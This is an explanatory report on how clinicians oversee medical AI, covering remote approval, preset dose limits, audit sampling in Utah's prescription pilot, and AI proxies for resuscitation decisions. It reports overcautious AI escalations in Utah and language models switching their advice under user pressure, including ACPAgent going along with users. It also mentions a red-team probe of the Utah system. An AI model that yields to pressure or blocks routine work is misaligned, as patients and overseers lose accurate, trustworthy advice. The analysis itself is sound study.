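The division in MASAI has the strongest support. MASAI was the only randomized trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results when Gommers and colleagues published theirs, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. Random assignment makes it unlikely that differences among the women or their radiologists explain the difference in cancers found. The trial also followed women for up to two years to find cancers missed at screening, which no other study in the table has yet done. If single reading had missed many more cancers, interval cancers should have been more common in the AI group, but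 they were not, within the 20% margin.

MASAI did not measure mortality, and interval cancers are only a stand-in for deaths. The trial also tested two changes together. Women in the AI group had fewer readers, but those readers had software to help them detect cancers, so the effects of the two changes cannot be separated. The software's help probably explains the extra cancers found, since removing a second reader would not by itself find more. A hospital that used the sorting rule without the detection support could not count on the same results.

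No trial in the table has randomly assigned women to different AI arrangements. EDITH may let the NHS make that comparison within one screening programme. In one arm, AI will grade the images before a specialist reads them, and in another it will check them afterwards, according to unwire.hk's *英啟動全球最大 AI 乳癌普查試驗 測試多數影像改由一名專科覆核* (2026). The first arm resembles the sorting in MASAI, and the second resembles the warning in PRAIM.

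## Remote approval, preset limits and later audit

A radiologist loses little by reading a mammogram without meeting the patient, because the image provides nearly all the information needed. Most other care requires someone to question patients, examine them and follow them over weeks or months. AI can now do parts of that work while the responsible clinician is elsewhere. The clinician can keep some control by approving the AI's plan later, setting limits before it starts, or checking a sample of its actions afterwards.

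### Remote approval and Google's AMIE

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a language-model system that questions patients by text and works out possible diagnoses. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a restricted version called g-AMIE, which may not give a patient a diagnosis or personal treatment advice. One part of g-AMIE holds the conversation, and another checks each reply for medical advice and rewrites it if necessary before the patient sees it. In one test conversation, a patient asked whether the problem could be cancer, and g-AMIE answered that it could not discuss specific possibilities. Once it has enough information, g-AMIE ends the conversation, writes a note with the patient's history, the likely diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient.

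A physician later opens the case in the "clinician cockpit", a screen the researchers designed with ten outpatient doctors. It shows the full transcript, the note and the draft message side by side. She can edit the note and the message, and must then either send the message or request a follow-up consultation. The patient learns nothing about diagnosis or treatment until the physician decides, so she is a human in the loop, but she can work through the cases whenever she has time. Closer supervision doesn't allow that. Vedadi and colleagues describe a chatbot called Mo, from the telehealth company Alan, for which a general practitioner must rate every reply within 15 minutes.

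A laboratory for clinical skills examinations wrote 60 cases on conditions the researchers chose, and actors played the patients in text conversations. Each actor went through the same case three times, once with g-AMIE, once with a primary care physician who had only a few years of experience, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians followed the same rule against giving advice as g-AMIE and wrote the same kind of note and message. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the cases in the cockpit without knowing who had questioned the patient, and 19 other physicians graded the results.

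| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer sent the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnoses | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |

The last row fits the idea that reviewers have less to correct in a stronger draft and more chances to make it worse. Reviewers' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. Vedadi and colleagues caution that this may partly be regression towards the mean, since an unusually good draft has more room to get worse than to get better. Reviewers and graders may also have wanted different things from a note, which has to serve the patient, the next doctor and the billing office. Reviewers did improve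 g-AMIE's recommendations for follow-up.

The graders judged the reviewer's decision appropriate in only half of g-AMIE's cases. In another 43.3%, they thought the reviewer had not edited the message properly.

The errors a remote reviewer can catch depend on the transcript. In one case, g-AMIE left a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen out of its reasoning and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A reviewer who reads the transcript can find that mistake. She cannot find a symptom that nobody asked about, though she may notice that the question is missing. g-AMIE covered 64% of the warning symptoms on each case's checklist, compared with 40% and 52% for the two groups of clinicians. Full coverage was not the goal, because a good clinician would not ask about every item.

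Reviewing a g-AMIE case took physicians about 40% less time than a full consultation by text. The saving over an ordinary visit could be smaller, because the consultation time comes from an earlier study and a typed consultation may take longer than a spoken one. Reviewing g-AMIE's cases took slightly longer than reviewing the clinicians' cases, probably because g-AMIE's notes were longer.

The study is weak evidence that g-AMIE takes a history better than clinicians do. The clinicians had no training in withholding advice, a practice that goes against how doctors learn to work, and the researchers say the study probably underestimates them. The patients were actors, and Google's parent company paid for the research.

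In a real clinic, the main weakness of remote approval would probably be delay, because requiring approval for all advice also holds back urgent advice. If a patient describes crushing chest pain at 11 p.m. and the physician opens her queue at 8 a.m., even a perfect draft arrives too late. Reviewers in the study often had to add a recommendation for more urgent care, whoever had written the draft. In interviews, they also said that the cockpit gave them too few ways to escalate a case or contact the patient. A working service would need an emergency route that does not wait for approval.

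### Preset limits and UpDoc

Remote approval works poorly for decisions that recur every few days. Many people with type 2 diabetes who take insulin need frequent dose changes, but they typically get them at clinic visits three to six months apart. If a clinician had to approve each change, she would have to make a decision for every patient every few days, whereas preset limits let her make one set of decisions at the start.

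In UpDoc, an app that the FDA cleared in December 2025, the clinician chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target range for blood sugar, the rule for adjusting the dose, and what should happen if blood sugar is too high or too low. The patient reports readings, meals, doses and symptoms by typing or talking to the app. According to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, a language model handles only the conversation, and a fixed algorithm calculates the next dose, so the same readings under the same plan always give the same dose.

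The FDA's clearance summary (2025) describes several limits. A single dose change cannot exceed 20% unless the clinician specifies otherwise. The dose can rise only every 3 to 10 days, depending on the insulin, but it can fall every day, which makes sense because too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar within hours. Repeated decreases trigger a clinician review. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the software locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

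Limiting the size of each dose change does not limit the total increase. A dose of 20 units that rises by 20% four times reaches about 41 units, which takes no more than 12 days at the shortest interval between changes. The maximum dose is therefore the clinician's most important setting.

The clinician can see the log of readings and doses and change the plan, but no one at the clinic approves an individual dose before the patient takes it. The patient is the last person who can stop a wrong dose, and can inject a different amount and record it in the app.

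The FDA cleared UpDoc as substantially equivalent to an older insulin calculator, and according to the clearance summary, the company did no clinical testing. The trial evidence comes from an earlier system. In *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (2023), Nayak, Vakili and colleagues randomly assigned 32 adults at four Stanford primary care clinics to a voice assistant on a smart speaker or to usual care for eight weeks. A clinician set each patient's starting dose, target range and adjustment rule. The patient then spent about two minutes a day reporting readings to the assistant, which followed fixed rules to give the dose. Digital Health Insights reports that UpDoc was founded three months after this trial.

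| After eight weeks | Voice assistant (16 people) | Usual care (16 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to the best dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |
| Blood sugar under control | 81% | 25% |
| Insulin taken as instructed | 83% | 50% |
| Average number of dose changes | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Episodes of mild low blood sugar | 11 | 10 |

The difference in control is large enough to be convincing even in so small a trial. The number of dose changes suggests that it arose because patients in usual care, who saw a diabetes clinician 1.3 times on average, had little opportunity to have their insulin adjusted. The trial therefore compared preset limits with infrequent care. It cannot show whether the assistant would do better than the nurses and pharmacists who adjust doses between visits in some health systems.

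The trial also shows that clinicians need to keep reviewing the limits after they set them. Within eight weeks, they changed the plan for four of the 16 patients, and three of those changes were to settings such as the target range or the maximum dose.

No one in either group had severe low blood sugar, but 16 people are too few to show that it is rare. Even if each person's risk were 17%, a group of 16 would have no cases about one time in 20. UpDoc's language model adds a risk that the trial did not test. If the app records a spoken reading of 118 as 180, the algorithm will calculate the dose from the wrong number. The 20% limit makes one such mistake less dangerous but does not detect it. Preset limits can also fail if the patient's condition changes and no one updates the plan, for example because the patient loses their appetite and doesn't mention it.

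### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is testing AI prescription renewals with later audit. The system, made by the company Doctronic, renews prescriptions for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically do not allow this, but Utah officials waived the requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. A 2024 law lets Utah suspend rules temporarily to test AI.

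To request a renewal, a patient confirms that they are in Utah. The system then checks their prescription history and asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and whether the medicine still works. If it finds no problem, it can send a pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. The patient pays $4. The system cannot start a new drug or change a treatment plan.

Preset limits also apply to Utah's AI prescription renewals. The system is permitted to handle 192 drugs, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the list excludes pain medications, injectables and drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The system must pass a case to a physician if it is complex, falls outside the guidelines or involves conflicting information.

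Physicians are to review less as the pilot goes on. In Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), a letter to the state's medical licensing board, officials describe three phases:

- In Phase One, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- In Phase Two, a physician reviews each renewal soon after the system has issued it.
- In Phase Three, physicians review only a random sample.

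In the terms used for other systems, the physician moves from being in the loop to being on the loop. Becker's reports that physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. After that, they review a random sample of about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. HLTH (2026) describes a further step to random audits as the AI gains more autonomy.

The results published so far come from Phase One, so they cover approval but not audit. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports on the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI escalated the remaining 28%, and physicians considered 31% of these escalations overly cautious.

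Out of 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend 720 renewals, and a physician would question about 65 of them. If the same rates held in Phase Three with a 10% sample, physicians would check 72 renewals afterward, including six or seven of the 65. The other 58 or so patients would receive their drugs without anyone asking for the missing information.

How much this matters depends on how serious the disagreements are. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a page on the pilot's status after about three months, describes the reported cases as no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk, and mentions no serious safety incidents. Doctronic supplied those analyses. Slides that the State of Utah prepared for the medical board report that physicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other, and that an independent evaluation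 has begun. Some of the 9% may therefore be ordinary variation between doctors. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study in which AI and human staff extracted quality measures from hospital records, and human error accounted for nearly half of the discrepancies. An audit that counts every disagreement as an AI error would be misleading, so a third person needs to settle disputed cases.

Agreement can also be misleading, because the physicians judged each renewal from information the AI had gathered. The patient's usual medical record might show something the AI failed to ask about, such as a new pregnancy. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to require access to that record in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), and the slides for the medical board list improved record requirements among the changes to the pilot.

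In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, because the physician has to reassess the dose, side effects and interactions. The state refused, saying that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That answers the objection for Phase One, but the pilot is meant to test whether the state can safely remove that review. Officials reply that the system must first prove consistently safe, and that they can change or cancel the pilot.

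Michelle Mello of Stanford warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes a tool after its adoption without the same scrutiny. She also says the contract is unclear about who is responsible for injuries. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, sees serious risks to patients and clinicians in using AI without a physician's input. Becker's Hospital Review reports a concern that patients with substance use disorders could manipulate the system to obtain drugs. An outside team that deliberately tried to misuse the system found possible vulnerabilities, though the state office considers harm to ordinary users unlikely. There is no solid evidence of benefit yet, and the state plans to measure most outcomes in the later phases.

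### What an audit sample can detect

Suppose that the AI makes a harmful error in 1 of every 1,000 renewals, and that physicians audit 300 renewals chosen at random. The chance that any one of these is free of harmful error is 0.999, and the chance that all 300 are is 0.999 multiplied by itself 300 times, which is 0.74. The audit therefore has only about a 26% chance of containing a single harmful error. If p is the error rate and n is the size of the sample, the general formula is:

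chance of at least one error in the sample = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Harmful errors | Sample of 300 | Sample of 1,000 | Sample of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 63% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 10% | 26% |

To have a 95% chance of including an error, an audit must sample about three times the average number of cases per error, or about 3,000 renewals if one in 1,000 is wrong. At a 10% sampling rate, the system must issue about 30,000 renewals to provide that sample.

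By the same arithmetic, if physicians review 250 renewals in a drug class and find no harmful errors, the true rate of harmful errors could still be as high as about 1.2%, because a class with that rate would show none in about one such review in 20. Pooling all the drugs gives a much larger sample, but could hide one drug with an unusually high rate.

These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every harmful error in the sample. If she recognises only half, the chance that an audit of 300 finds one falls from 26% to 14%. An auditor reading a tidy record afterwards may recognise even fewer, since clinicians making live decisions missed many planted errors in experiments.

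An audit can reveal a problem without protecting most of the people it affects. If the system issued 100,000 renewals a year at the same error rate, about 100 would be harmful, and a 10% sample would include about ten of them. Those ten would be enough to alert the state, but the other 90 patients would benefit only if officials searched for similar cases and reached them before the drugs did harm. With a 90-day supply, a review in the first week can still prevent much of the harm, but a review three months later cannot.

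Auditors are more likely to find a harmful error if they look where errors are most likely. Suppose that a tenth of renewals, perhaps those for patients with kidney disease or many other drugs, contain half of the harmful errors. A random sample of 300 from that group would have a 78% chance of containing at least one. This works only if the auditors have guessed correctly where the risk lies. They also need some cases drawn at random from all renewals, because the targeted sample cannot be used to estimate the overall error rate. Reports from pharmacists, patients and hospitals are needed too, because some harm appears only after the audit.

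### When no clinician is present

Audits follow the state's schedule, but a patient who suspects a mistake needs someone to review their own case. In Utah, patients and pharmacists can request a physician's review at any time. Medical Economics (2026) reports that patients whose requests the AI does not clear can have a free video visit with a physician.

Many patients in poorer countries have no route to a human who can answer for an AI's decision. In *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, Brown and Yamoah (2026) argue that such a route must be built into any diagnostic AI that acts without a clinician's review. When a clinician endorses an AI's output, the patient knows who is responsible and whom to ask. Without that review, the patient has no one to ask unless the designers have provided someone. The right to refuse a procedure or seek a human opinion is an old principle of consent,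 but patients cannot use it if they don't know that software made the decision. Brown and Yamoah therefore also want patients to be told that an AI is involved and given an explanation suited to their language and education.

They give three examples. In Tanzania, software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis can run at remote sites with no internet connection and no trained reader. Anyone it wrongly clears goes untreated and may infect others. In Zambia, researchers have shown that AI can screen accurately for diabetic eye disease and tuberculosis, but patients had no formal way to ask a clinician to verify a result. In Ghana, mobile phone companies and health platforms run chatbots that assess symptoms, and some users rely mainly on the chatbot's advice to decide whether to seek care.

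Brown and Yamoah rely on published documents and acknowledge that nobody has systematically studied how patients in the region experience these systems. Some clinics may offer an informal second look that no document records. The examples show that the formal route is missing, but not how often patients need it.

These systems exist because clinicians are scarce, so requiring a clinician at every site would defeat their purpose and leave some patients with no test at all. Letting patients request human review would take far less staff time than reviewing every case. If 2% of 1,000 patients asked for a check, a clinician would review 20 cases, and could do so from another town. Vedadi and colleagues describe a working example in India, where community health workers with only a few weeks of training put questions to a chatbot on WhatsApp. When the chatbot cannot answer, the question goes to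 nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply. That route serves the health workers, though, and a patient who uses a chatbot alone would need a separate route to human review.

Rajiva Gupta, the physician who wrote in Hindustan Times about human-AI teams, warns that India could end up with AI-only care for people who cannot afford a doctor. He would automate low-risk administrative work first, and expand clinical uses only after testing and auditing them among Indian patients.

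Human review that happens only when patients ask for it will miss many of the worst errors. Patients have a reason to object to a false alarm, but someone whom the software wrongly clears of tuberculosis will probably go home relieved. A clinic could reach some of these patients by offering human review to anyone still coughing after a set number of weeks, so that they would not have to suspect the software to get a second opinion.

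## Family members and human witnesses in end-of-life decisions

A later test can reveal that software wrongly cleared a patient of tuberculosis, but no test can show whether doctors were right not to try to restart a dying woman's heart, because that depends on what she would have wanted.

In many countries, a relative who decides for an adult without capacity (the ability to make her own decisions) must choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into a factual question, what the patient would decide now if she could, and the ethical claim that doctors should act on the answer. If nobody knows enough to answer the question, the decision is based on the patient's best interests instead.

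A patient who needs a proxy cannot say what they would want, so researchers test proxies on imagined scenarios while patients can still speak for themselves. The patients' answers are only a stand-in for what they would want later, since serious illness can change preferences radically, as *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* points out.

End-of-life decisions have no certain answer to check against. A person overseeing an AI can still correct factual errors, but much of her value lies in what she knows about the patient, or in making the decision one the family can accept.

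### What the clinician, the relative and the witness add

Suppose a woman with advanced cancer has always said that she does not want to die attached to machines. An AI proxy trained on her recorded wishes recommends against cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), the chest compressions and breaths given when a heart stops.

A patient's doctor might notice that she collapsed because of a treatable infection and could go home if she survived. Her daughter might know that she changed her mind last month and now wants to live until a grandchild is born. A witness who was present when she recorded her wishes could confirm that she answered the questions herself, rather than her son answering for her. Each of them could show a different reason why the AI's recommendation is unsafe, and none could easily replace another.

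The relative also has a stake in the decision because she will live with it. Being asked may give her a chance to say goodbye and to feel that she did right by her mother. A hospital could value that even if her opinion never changed the outcome. But her stake can also distort her judgment, which is why the rules on witnesses often exclude family.

### How often relatives predict correctly

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler published the best-known review of proxy accuracy in 2006. It covered 16 studies in which patients said whether they would want treatments such as CPR or a ventilator in hypothetical scenarios, and their proxies separately guessed their answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* lists 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and proxies, and 19,526 pairs of answers. More than 90% of the scenarios involved life-saving or life-sustaining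 treatment. Proxies guessed correctly 68% of the time. According to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate*, proxies chosen by the patients did no better than next of kin assigned by law.

Results are much the same in studies of imagined dementia and similar conditions. The median agreement in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* is 71%, with a range of 33% to 100%.

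A 2026 article, *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, goes further and claims that proxies are no more reliable than chance. If most patients give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, a score of 68% should be compared with always guessing that answer, not with a coin toss. If 68% of patients wanted a treatment, a stranger who always said yes would also score 68%.

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports a study in which patients chose treatments for imagined strokes and proxies predicted their choices. In one scenario, proxies correctly predicted 96% of 200 patients' choices between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, and only one of the five who refused it had a proxy who predicted this. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.18 here and slightly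 below zero in another scenario, although raw agreement across the study was 76.5%. Proxies therefore do worst for the patients who need them most, those with unusual wishes.

Family members who ask for treatment that a patient would have refused may know the patient's wishes well. In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, people believed that they should respect their partner's wishes but could not entirely put their own aside, and their errors could reflect their own attitude to risk. One study found that 78% of proxies, mainly white, educated American women, focused more on the patient's well-being than on their preferences.

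Clinicians do not reliably know patients' wishes either. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* describes a study at several hospitals in which the care orders in the medical record matched patients' stated preferences in only 30.2% of cases.

### Whether planning conversations help

Advance care planning should help proxies predict patients' wishes more accurately, since a daughter who has asked her mother about CPR no longer has to guess. Some small studies support this. In a 1994 study of 50 patient-proxy pairs, Sulmasy and colleagues found that earlier discussion was associated with a 29% increase in proxies' accuracy. In a 1997 study of 60 pairs, proxies who had listened to the patient discuss her values with a researcher also made more accurate predictions.

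However, the 2006 review found no significant improvement from earlier discussion. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, cites later research with similar results, in which talking made proxies less likely to answer "don't know" but did not clearly make their answers more accurate. Conversations can also give partners confidence that they are deciding correctly. If they become more confident without becoming more accurate, a relative may overrule an AI's correct prediction with more conviction.

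The results look better when researchers measure the care that patients receive. In a 2010 trial in Melbourne, Detering and colleagues randomly assigned 309 hospital patients aged 80 or over to usual care or to planning with a trained facilitator, who encouraged them to involve their families. Among the 56 who died within six months, doctors and family knew and followed the wishes of 25 of 29 patients in the planning group, compared with 8 of 27 in the usual-care group. Bereaved relatives in the planning group also reported less stress, anxiety and depression.

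These findings can both be true. The accuracy studies measure how well relatives guess a patient's wishes, whereas facilitated planning records those wishes so that relatives don't have to guess. The Melbourne trial took place in one hospital and its main result rests on 56 deaths, but it suggests that families benefit from knowing what the patient decided. An AI that helped patients state their wishes clearly might bring some of the same relief, though the trial used human facilitators and provides no direct evidence about AI.

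### What witness rules guard against

A written advance directive takes effect when its maker can no longer confirm or explain it, so witness rules protect against forgery, pressure and confusion at the time of signing. California's Probate Code, for example, requires two adult witnesses or a notary. The witnesses declare that they know the signer or have seen proof of identity, that she signed or acknowledged the document in their presence, and that she appears to be of sound mind and free from duress, fraud and undue influence.

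The code also bars the proxy a patient appoints from serving as a witness, because the document gives him power over her. It bars her health care provider and the provider's employees as well, because they have an interest in which treatment she receives. At least one witness must be neither a relative nor an heir. A nursing home resident also needs a patient advocate or ombudsman to sign, since almost everyone she meets there may be an employee.

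In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 lets a person refuse most future treatments without any formality, but a refusal of life-sustaining treatment must be written, signed and witnessed, and must state that it applies even if life is at risk. In Singapore, a person can sign an Advance Medical Directive to refuse extraordinary life-sustaining treatment in a terminal illness. The directive needs two witnesses who do not stand to gain from the person's death, and one of them must be a doctor.

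All these witnesses vouch only for the day of signing, which may be ten years before the document is needed. About 30% of patients change their preferences about end-of-life care unpredictably, according to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* notes that most people never write a directive, and that existing directives often fail to cover the situation that arises. A person who lives alone may also struggle to find the two eligible witnesses the rules require.

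An AI proxy would complicate the witness's task. A paper directive stays the same after signing, so the witness knows what she has witnessed. But if an AI keeps learning about the patient, or its maker replaces the underlying model, the proxy that later represents the patient is no longer the one the patient trained in front of the witness. Either the AI would have to stop changing at the signing, or each important change would need a new signing.

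### ACPAgent, an AI proxy tested in Singapore

Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) let people try such a proxy and then asked what they would want from one. Their study, *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, appeared at the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction. In Singapore, doctors deciding on resuscitation consider a patient's advance care plan and the instructions of a legally appointed proxy, but they are not bound by either and act in the patient's best interests.

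The participants were 15 adults aged 41 to 68 with personal or family experience of serious illness. Six of them could not name anyone they trusted to decide for them. In four workshops, they watched a two-minute video on advance care planning, read a sheet about CPR and then trained ACPAgent, a web application built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each participant chose the activities that made life worthwhile and the goals that mattered most in serious illness, such as avoiding suffering or not being a burden. They also rated from 1 to 10 how much pain and cost they would accept to live longer.

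Every participant then went through five scenarios and decided in each whether they would want CPR:

- a treatable infection in someone managing cancer fairly well
- cancer that has become incurable, with one to two years to live
- a patient left bedbound by chemotherapy
- a move to a nursing home when money is tight
- a possible stroke with weeks to live, no recorded wishes and relatives who disagree

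Participants recorded their own choice and reasons before ACPAgent showed its recommendation and reasoning. They then said whether they agreed and what ACPAgent should consider next time. The "training" consisted of adding the participant's preferences and latest feedback to the next prompt, without altering the model.

In the group discussions afterwards, Sim and colleagues identified four roles that participants imagined for the agent, and sorted them by how much the AI would do by itself and how much control a person would keep.

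| Role | AI's autonomy | Human control | What participants wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitor in decision support | Low | High | Questions and details that help them decide |
| Educational tool | Low | Low | Practice with hard choices, and a way to start family conversations |
| Legal proxy | High | Low | An advocate for their recorded wishes if relatives or doctors object |
| Proxy with human sign-off | High | High | An AI that speaks for them while a person stays responsible |

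People asked for a human for different reasons. A 41-year-old woman trusted the agent because she had trained it, but wanted somebody to witness that she had gone through the process: "It's just so cold when it's just me and the bot." A 48-year-old man trusted only the doctor, as the expert. Another man expected doctors to consult the family even if a plan existed, because relatives might want proper closure. A fourth person thought a decision about life support was too painful for software to make, although he had agreed with ACPAgent in four of the five scenarios.

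Others wanted the agent because it was not a relative or a doctor. A 62-year-old woman would have trusted it over relatives who wanted her to live whatever happened, and over doctors, who she believed were legally required to perform CPR. One man's experience illustrates her fear. His mother had asked for a quiet death, but in the panic of her last hours he told the doctor something else. A 45-year-old widow, by contrast, chose CPR in most scenarios, even though she doubted that it works, so that her children would know somebody had tried. Her children's feelings were part of her own wishes, so an AI that dismissed those feelings as interference would have misrepresented her.

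A legal proxy would have to hold its position when a family argues with it, and current language models may not. In *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026), models gave advice on written medical cases to a speaker who was either neutral or in favour of an inferior option. By the fifth turn, the models had switched their advice about 15% of the time with a neutral speaker and 45% of the time with one who favoured the inferior option. Whether the speaker was the patient or a caregiver made almost no difference. The cases were not about AI proxies, but a proxy that yields to relatives as readily as to the patient cannot protect the patient's wishes from them. Two of the Singapore participants had already noticed that ACPAgent tended to go along with what they told it.

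Sim and colleagues favour an AI "advocate", a role between tool and proxy, that replays and explains a person's recorded values without making the final decision. They see a practical problem with compulsory sign-off, because it assumes that a suitable relative or professional is available, and the shortage of such people is a main reason for building an AI proxy. A witness is easier to find than a confidant, since a witness does not need to know the patient.

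### Recounting the 86.7% agreement

The study's headline result is that participants agreed with ACPAgent in 65 of 75 cases, or 86.7%. That figure counts agreement after participants had read the recommendation and its reasons. The paper's table of individual decisions also shows what each person chose beforehand:

| | Cases | Share of 75 |
|---|---|---|
| ACPAgent matched the participant's first choice | 56 | 74.7% |
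| ACPAgent differed, and the participant then accepted its answer | 9 | 12.0% |
| ACPAgent differed, and the participant still disagreed | 10 | 13.3% |

ACPAgent's recommendations matched participants' choices about CPR in roughly 75% of cases. It was wrong more often when participants had declined CPR, recommending it in 13 of those 43 cases, than when they had wanted it, recommending against it in 6 of 32.

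Even the 75% match rate depends heavily on the scenarios. Most participants wanted CPR in the first two and refused it in the last three. A rule that predicted this pattern for everyone would have matched 53 of the 75 choices, compared with ACPAgent's 56. The rule benefits unfairly from hindsight, and the sample is too small to separate 53 from 56, but the result gives little support to the claim that the agent had learned what made each participant different.

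When ACPAgent contradicted a participant, the participant accepted its answer 9 times out of 19. Sim and colleagues call this unexpected and suggest that the agent's reasoning helped people reflect. They may be right, since most participants were new to such decisions, and reconsidering CPR after reading a good argument is not an error. But people may also have deferred to a fluent explanation, or been kind to an agent they had just trained. The 62-year-old woman who wanted the agent to protect her from unwanted CPR had refused CPR in the third scenario, but when ACPAgent recommended it, she reported that this matched what she wanted.

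The two explanations have the same consequence for sign-off. If a hospital had asked only for approval, it would have recorded 87% agreement without knowing that 9 of the 65 approvals reversed a choice the person had already made. People in the study signed for themselves, so they had the authority to change their minds. A relative or doctor who signs for an unconscious patient has no authority to change the patient's choice, and usually knows less about what the patient would say. To get an independent judgment, the hospital could ask the relative to write down her own prediction before she sees the AI's. She might still defer to the AI, but the hospital could then see that she had changed her answer.

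Human advice can also change the wishes it is meant to inform. In *Impact of Large Language Model-Generated versus Clinician-Generated Advice on Resuscitation Preferences*, Yu, He and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned emergency department patients with advanced cancer to advice from a language model or from clinicians. The model's advice was no less effective than the clinicians' at influencing patients' stated wishes. A clinician who signs off on an AI proxy is not a neutral check if the same clinician advised the patient when she formed her preferences.

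*P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a project page from NUS Medicine at the National University of Singapore, cites the 86.7% as agreement in an early prototype of the system its researchers are developing. Readers could easily mistake it for predictive accuracy and compare it with the 68% for human proxies. The 74.7% figure is a fairer comparison, although the scenarios and the people were still different.

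### Predicting a patient's wishes from data

ACPAgent needs the patient to train it in time, whereas a patient preference predictor is meant for people who never recorded their wishes. Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed such a predictor in 2014, according to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*. They suggested large surveys that would record people's characteristics, values and treatment choices in imagined situations. A statistical model would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what an unconscious patient probably wants.

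*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) tested this idea with survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland, training three models to predict whether a person would want CPR. One used only demographic facts, another used information likely to be in health records, and the third added details of personal preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' own partners. The best was 70.6% accurate, a modest gain over the 68% for human proxies in the older review. The comparison with partners is more informative because it concerns the same people, though it covers only one yes-or-no question.

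Researchers have so far tested language models on easier tasks. Cheng, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, reports that GPT-4 predicted choices between two treatments with 70.5% accuracy after seeing examples of a patient's other choices. With five examples it scored 53%, barely better than guessing. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, which appears to describe the same project, says the data were synthetic and represented 50 patients choosing between cancer treatments that differed in survival, health limits and cost. Cheng compares GPT-4's accuracy with that of human proxies, but no relatives took part. No published study appears to have compared how well a language model and a patient's own relatives predict the same wishes.

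Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, proposed a language model adapted to one person's own writing and records. Their predictor, known as P4, addresses a common objection to the survey-based version, that a patient's treatment should follow from her own values and not from her age, race or income. The personal version has also drawn criticism, including a reply titled *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*. One difficulty is that the tool works best for people who have written a great deal about their values, whose families may already know what those values are.

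What a person writes about her future can also be wrong. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* gives the example of someone whose social media posts say that she would rather die than live with a serious spinal injury. Many people with such injuries find their lives better than they expected, and an algorithm that relied on her posts would repeat the mistake. A relative relying on old conversations could make the same mistake, but a relative at the bedside may also see how the patient is adapting.

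Fairness is also a problem. According to *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025), medical records often leave out the preferences of marginalised patients. Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of historical mistrust. A model trained on those orders might predict that a Black patient wants CPR because other Black patients distrusted their hospitals, regardless of her own views.

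The most basic objection, which would remain even if the predictions were perfect, comes from ethicists who hold that respect for a person's autonomy depends on how others reach a decision and on who makes it. On that view, a daughter who thinks through what her mother cared about honours her in a way that a correct prediction does not. Defenders of the predictors can reply that the patient also has an interest in receiving the treatment she would have chosen, and that relatives get that choice wrong in about a third of cases. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* adds that deciding is stressful for relatives, who may feel solely responsible for a life-or-death guess.

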